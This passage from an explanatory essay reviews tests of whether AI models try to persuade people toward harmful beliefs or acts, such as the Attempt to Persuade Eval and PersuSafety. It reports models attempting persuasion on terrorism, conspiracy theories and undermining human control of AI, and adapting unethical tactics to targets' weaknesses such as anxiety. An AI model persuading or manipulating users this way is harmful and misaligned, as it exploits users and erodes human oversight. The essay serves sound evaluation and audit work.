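The prompts are also simple, everyday scenarios, so a model could do well on them and still give in to an operator determined to keep customers. OpenAI describes the suite as part of a wider set of tests that includes more detailed ones for sycophancy and truthfulness.

### Will the model argue for something harmful?

Some tests concern the goal of the persuasion more than its technique. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues built in 2025, measures whether a model will try to talk someone into a given belief or action. It covers 600 topics, from the superiority of cake over pie to conspiracy theories, terrorism and torture. The test works like this:

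1. The evaluator instructs the model to persuade a user of a statement.
2. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing strongly.
3. They talk for three rounds.
4. One judge identifies refusals, and another decides whether each remaining message is an attempt to persuade.

An attempt at persuasion counts whether or not it succeeds. The verdicts didn't depend much on the choice of judge. When five models judged the same conversations, they found that GPT-4o had attempted persuasion on 56% to 65% of the most harmful topics, depending on the judge.

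Kowal and colleagues also asked GPT-4o directly for help with the acts described in 100 of those topics. It refused every time, but it tried to persuade the simulated user to commit 59 of the acts. So a company can't assume that a model that refuses to help with a crime will also refuse to try to persuade someone to commit one.

In the February 2026 update, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the most harmful topics, but they refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of the most harmful topics, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure fell to about 25% with Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning set to "high", and was 75% with a milder instruction. Because settings can change the score this much, evaluators should report them along with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all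 released newer models since.

This test combines parts of both rules. Like a method ban, it requires only a transcript, but its topics were chosen because successful persuasion would be so harmful. For such topics, counting attempts is a reasonable way to apply a harm threshold. Suppose a company values the harm of a violent attack at $10 million and has a threshold of $200. An attempt to persuade someone to carry out the attack reaches the threshold if it has even a 1 in 50,000 chance of succeeding, so the company hardly needs to measure efficacy. Counting attempts doesn't work for persuading someone to buy a $12 subscription, because a $12 loss is below the threshold even if the attempt succeeds.

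*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the goal and the technique together. Its framework, PersuSafety, has 472 tasks with an unethical goal, such as a financial scam, and 100 with a neutral one. One model plays the persuader and another the target. People check whether the persuader refuses, and a model judge looks for 15 unethical strategies in the conversations that go ahead. Human reviewers found 92.6% of the judge's verdicts correct.

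Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most likely to refuse an unethical task, but it used unethical strategies heavily in those it accepted. These models are now old, and the comparison is imperfect because each model's strategies were observed only on the tasks it accepted. A model that refuses nearly everything is therefore compared on a different and probably less typical set of tasks.

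An evaluator should report how often a model accepts harmful tasks, how often it manipulates in the tasks it accepts, and the product of the two rates. Suppose one model accepts 10% of harmful tasks and manipulates in 80% of those, while another accepts 90% and manipulates in 30%. The first model looks worse if the evaluator counts only accepted tasks, but it manipulates in 8% of all harmful tasks, compared with 27% for the second.

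The neutral tasks are closer to ordinary business use, since selling a subscription isn't harmful in itself. Liu and colleagues found that models adapted their unethical tactics to a target's weaknesses, such as anxiety, even when the goal was neutral. Models also used more of these tactics when they were under pressure to succeed or when the persuader stood to benefit. A test for the subscription case should therefore include operators who set demanding sales targets, because a polite request to mention the product's advantages may not elicit these tactics.

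### What an outsider can audit

A researcher, journalist or regulator can check much of a company's compliance with a method ban without its help. If an assistant invents a deadline in 1% of cancellations, an outsider who tries to cancel 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single transcript and a price list that shows no deadline are enough to prove the assistant broke the rule. Proving compliance is harder. If the outsider finds nothing in 300 attempts, the rate is probably below 1%, but with a million cancellations that could still mean thousands of invented deadlines.

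Testing a model can also be quick. Kowal and colleagues published the code for their test, which takes about ten minutes to run on a model from a commercial provider. Begmuratov partly reproduced the test during a five-week course and found that four models with downloadable weights tried to promote conspiracy theories 85–100% of the time.

What an outsider can find out depends on the access they have.

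| Access | Method ban | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The product, as a customer | Can find guilt trips and other visible techniques | Can find dangerous replies, but not how many people act on them |
| The model, as an operator | Can test it under many different instructions | Can also run trials with small stakes |
| The operator's instructions and records | Can check whether a deadline was real and who asked for pressure | Can count refunds and complaints |
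| The AI company's conversation logs | Can estimate how often a technique occurs in real use | Can see which users seemed to be at risk |
| Follow-up data on users and a comparison group | Not needed | Can estimate the extra harm |

An outsider usually has only the first two kinds of access. These are enough to catch a company breaking a method ban, but not to measure how often its model uses the banned methods on real customers. The most useful evidence for a harm threshold is in the last row, and often nobody has it, including the company.

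User complaints can't reliably show whether a model complies, because users may not recognise that it has manipulated them, as Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. Chan wants developers to publish a test result for every behaviour in their model specs, or explain why there isn't one. Chan also wants them to report regularly on how models behave after release and to describe any serious violations. Regulators may already be entitled to some of this information. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give their model specs to the EU's AI Office. Chan thinks they may also have to document how well their models follow the parts that bear on systemic risks, which include harmful manipulation.

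Publishing scores could put companies under pressure to show good results, and Chan warns that such companies might write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. A company with a method ban could improve its score by removing a technique from its list of banned methods, so an auditor should compare the wording of the rules as well as the scores from one year to the next.

Outside audits can change what companies do. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the Attempt to Persuade Eval, gave its first results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that all three companies then had model versions that made far fewer attempts to persuade. Gemini 3 Pro's later score shows that the improvement may not last, so auditors have to repeat the test for each new model.

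Under a harm threshold, an outsider without data on users can at least check the company's estimate. In the medicine case, the company could publish the share of users it expects to stop their tablets, the reply it used as a baseline and the value it placed on a stroke. If that share were 1%, a doctor could object that it is far too low for people who already doubt their prescription.
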